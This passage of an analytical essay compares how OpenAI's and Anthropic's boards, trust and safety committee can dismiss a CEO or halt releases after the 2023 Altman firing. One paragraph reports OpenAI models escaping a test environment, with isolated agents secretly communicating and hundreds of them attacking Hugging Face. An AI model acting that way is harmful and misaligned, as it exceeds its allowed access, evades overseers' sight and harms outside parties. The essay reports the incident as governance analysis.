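Many observers blamed the way the directors carried out the firing. A November 2023 commentary from the business school IMD described "an air of desperate amateurishness". WilmerHale's findings about the lack of an inquiry, notice and a hearing support that criticism, as does Sutskever's testimony that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

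Toner and McCauley gave a different explanation in The Economist in May 2024. They stood by the decision to fire Altman, as Business Insider reported, and wrote that his long-standing behaviour had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols". They argued more broadly that a company cannot reliably govern itself under the pressure of enormous profits, and that without external oversight, self-regulation "will end up unenforceable" (quoted in Time, 2024). They wanted governments to regulate AI companies.

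Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims about events at OpenAI. They pointed out that, after the old board asked them to serve, they had first commissioned an external review. The review is a serious answer to accusations about Altman, but it can't show whether a more careful board would have succeeded. Each pair also had something to defend. A faulty structure partly excuses Toner and McCauley for how the dismissal went, and the review vindicated the settlement that had put Taylor and Summers on the board.

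The strongest criticisms of how the directors carried out the firing concern steps they could easily have taken. They could have questioned Sutskever more closely about which claims he knew firsthand. After the dismissal, when they no longer needed secrecy to protect the vote, they could have published specific examples of what Altman had failed to tell them. The criticism that they gave Altman no notice or hearing is weaker, because Sutskever believed that Altman would stop the process if he found out, and Toner believed that Altman was already trying to remove her. According to Wang, Sutskever called the attempt to remove Altman a "Hail Mary". If the directors were right about Altman, some of what WilmerHale described as haste was a response to Altman's seat on the board that was judging him.

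The actions of Murati and Sutskever are the best evidence on whether a fuller explanation would have made Altman's dismissal last. Murati had supplied most of the evidence against him and Sutskever had compiled it, yet she wanted Altman to stay and he voted to bring him back. Their reason was fear for the company, not that the accusations had turned out to be false. Murati feared that it would collapse, and Sutskever told the jury that he "didn't want it to be destroyed". This suggests that publishing the memo might not have overcome the threat posed by the staff letter and Microsoft's job offers, though better preparation might have reduced it.

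Toner and McCauley's structural explanation accounts for the board's lack of information better than for the five days after the dismissal. The directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from people outside management a year before they made the mistakes that WilmerHale listed, and a better-planned dismissal would not have changed that. But during that year they could have ordered regular reports from management and filled the seats that fell vacant in 2023. The bylaws let them do both without anyone else's permission.

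## The rules OpenAI and Anthropic adopted afterwards

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those it affects. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after the attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed for changes. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out the terms.

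### OpenAI's control through Class N stock

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). A stake that size wouldn't normally let it choose the board, but it also holds Class N stock, which gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. The memorandum uses the word "sole" only for appointments, which leaves open whether other stockholders could also vote a director out, though they could not choose the replacement.

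The Foundation can give up its Class N stock if its own board decides to. It must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to any material cut in the stock's rights. This gives the state time to go to court, but no power to veto the change.

The larger stake also means the nonprofit could lose more money by firing the CEO. In 2023 it held a very small share of the equity. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that its shares were worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and the Foundation pays for its charitable work out of that wealth. None of this money belongs to the directors personally, but if a firing halved the company's value, it would now also halve the value of the charity's main asset.

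### The votes needed to dismiss Altman now

The company's board can dismiss its chief executive directly. If it refuses, the Foundation can replace enough of the directors and leave the dismissal to the new board.

Nearly the same people sit on both boards, which weakens this second route. Until September 2026 the computer scientist Zico Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. If the Foundation has eleven directors and nine of them, including Altman, sit on both boards, a majority of the Foundation's board is six. The two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board can supply two of those votes, so at least four must come from people who also direct the company.

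Removing the chief executive directly takes five votes on the company's nine-member board. Going through the Foundation takes four of the shared directors instead of five, so the outsiders decide the matter only if the shared directors split four to five. If all nine vote together, the outsiders can't change the outcome.

These vote counts are based on a simple majority, the rule before the restructuring. A two-thirds rule at the Foundation would require eight votes, at least six of them from shared directors. The second route would then be harder than the first, even with the outsiders' votes.

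Altman is the only employee among the nine directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards, so the other eight could vote against him without risking their jobs. Sitting on both boards doesn't make them loyal to him, but Not For Private Gain argues that a majority of the directors have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the AI sector. Two who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

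The second outsider is Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Delaware had required that at least two Foundation directors not sit on the company's board within a year of the restructuring, and Christiano's appointment met that requirement on time. California's version of the requirement refers to a "current" director, which suggests that the state expected someone to leave the company's board. OpenAI added a new Foundation director instead, so the number of shared directors did not fall.

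### The power to stop a release

Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano has joined. The committee is part of the Foundation's board and can require safety changes or halt a model's release, even when the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The restructuring also bars the company's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions.

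Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for assessing dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a designated substitute decides whether a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The committee acts as a check on that decision, so it can overrule Altman on a particular model without replacing him.

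The committee has used this power, at least in a mild form. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had "sort of formally requested a delay" twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best available evidence that a body with a duty to the mission can slow a frontier lab down, but it is thin, because OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved or how long the delays lasted. It also doesn't show what would happen if management refused a request.

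On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain could not determine whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes. It reports that OpenAI later gave the committee oversight of the investigation.

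The attack happened during internal testing, before any release the committee could have halted. The committee's mandate covers "model development and deployment", so it could have stepped in, but only if it knew about the attack. When OpenAI slowed its training in August, partly in response to the attack, Not For Private Gain attributed the decision to the company.

Kolter has the right to attend all meetings of the company's board and to receive the information its directors regularly get. That is better access than many outside overseers have, but it would not have helped with ChatGPT's launch in 2022, because an observer who relies on the board's information doesn't learn what management hasn't told the board. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company.

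Opinion on the whole settlement is divided. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said it "requires primacy for safety and security". In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the committee needed more independence, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. A coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits wanted OpenAI to hand its assets to a separate charity.

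The nonprofit-law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals did. But she worried about directors who serve on both boards, for whom "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Taylor, who chairs both, gave the critics some support at the 2026 trial when he described the nonprofit Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Under the agreements with the states, the Foundation is supposed to ensure safety as well as make grants.

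### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it gives its removal power to people outside the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and removes a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust's share of the board would grow over time to a majority.

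Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus of 26 October, part of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of stock, two of which consist of a single share each. The trust holds one, the Class T share, which elects and removes four of the seven directors. A company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other, the Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Neither share gives its holder any claim on profits.

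Class A is the ordinary stock that the public can buy. Class N, unrelated to OpenAI's stock of the same name, carries almost no votes and belongs mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google. Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, whose holders vote only on "certain limited matters".

The four directors the trust elects would have to outvote the other three to dismiss Dario Amodei. If they were unwilling, the trustees could replace them and let the new directors decide. The founders' 50.1% doesn't help Amodei at this stage, because the Class F share has no vote on the trust's directors.

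That majority exists only when the trust fills its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, noted in early October that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, two of whom were Amodei and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board. A tied vote would have left him in his job. The trust could have ended the even split at any time by filling the seat.

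*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees at the time of the prospectus: Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was vacant. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but the founders helped choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

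The trust has no equivalent of the OpenAI committee's power over releases. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Before the share sale, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Trustees who objected would have had to work through the directors they elect.

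### Who can overrule the trust

Accounts of how Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can be amended differ, mostly because they describe different dates. Anthropic's outside lawyers set out the original terms in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. A supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required share would grow over time. The lawyers called this "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees".

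The post by loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation as it stood in early October 2026. The trust's share could become ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. The author presumed that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the later prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The cover page is consistent with this, since it says the trust "generally" has authority over its directors and gives employees a vote on limited matters, but it doesn't specify what majority is needed. Mowshowitz's account is the only one of these based on the terms for the share sale, and the stockholder supermajority of 2023 may not carry over to those terms. In any vote that counts the Class F share, outside investors have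 at most 49.9% and could not prevail without the founders.

A 2026 Harvard Law paper relied on the older arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the paper rated Anthropic's design above OpenAI's but described the tension between mission and investors as unresolved at Anthropic. The difference it identified was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. That power protects investors from foolish trustees, but it also weakens trustees who need to stand up to investors.

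Fortune's coverage also mentioned Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that kept an independent board to protect its social mission when Unilever bought it in 2000. But Unilever kept the right to appoint the company's chief executive. OpenAI's Foundation is in a stronger position because it chooses the directors who appoint OpenAI's chief executive.

If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given a formal role to the people most likely to side with a dismissed founder. Four of the seven co-founders, who include Amodei, can direct the Class F share. A report on the draft prospectus, republished as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), lists the grounds for removing a founder from this group: quitting, dying, selling too many shares, or removal for "cause". A founder dismissed as chief executive without cause would therefore apparently still help direct the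 share. The founders lose the share only after their group has had fewer than three of the original seven for 90 days.

An employee vote might still be healthier than what happened at OpenAI in 2023. Staff could oppose a dismissal without threatening to destroy the company, and their votes would be counted. The trustees would know beforehand whom they had to persuade.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
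| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The company's board | The company's board |
| How the controlling body can force it | The Foundation's board replaces company directors, who then vote | The trust replaces up to four of seven directors, who then vote |
| Who can override the controlling body | The Foundation can surrender its own Class N stock, after 21 days' notice to California | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading; a stockholder supermajority under the 2023 terms |
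| Who has money at stake | The Foundation (about 26% in October 2025), Microsoft, employees and other investors | Founders, employees, public shareholders and partners such as Amazon and Google; the trustees have none |

### What rules can and cannot fix

Both companies now have two layers, a controlling body and a company board beneath it. Having two layers helps mainly when the company's directors come under pressure to resign, as they did in November 2023. If Anthropic's directors gave in, the trustees could appoint others the next day. At OpenAI, most members of the controlling body would be the same people who had just given in as company directors. Adding directors who serve only on the Foundation's board would therefore strengthen the removal power more than further refining the Class N stock.

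OpenAI's rules have an advantage over Anthropic's because its committee can delay a model without dismissing the chief executive. Nobody then has to find a successor over a weekend, which probably explains why the committee could use its power at least twice without a public fight. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power. They can only replace directors, so they will tend to tolerate a lot before they act.

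Rules can also require a minimum number of outsiders on a board, which OpenAI's old bylaws did not. They are less effective at getting seats filled promptly, as Anthropic's vacancy shows, or at getting managers to report bad news without being asked.

The financial pressure has changed since 2023. Anthropic's employees no longer depend on a single tender offer that a crisis might cancel, but anyone holding its stock can watch the price fall within minutes of a dismissal. By Lichtenberg's figures, each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. These were worth roughly $21 billion at the 20 November closing price reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces their personal stake in the share price but does not eliminate it.

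Suppliers have kept their leverage too. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to finance some of its payments, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November 2026. It can influence the company without a vote on the chief executive, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023.

No charter can stop staff from leaving. Both companies are based in San Francisco, and California law makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable. Anthropic's own founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and built a rival. A board can still prepare a successor and try to keep the researchers' trust.
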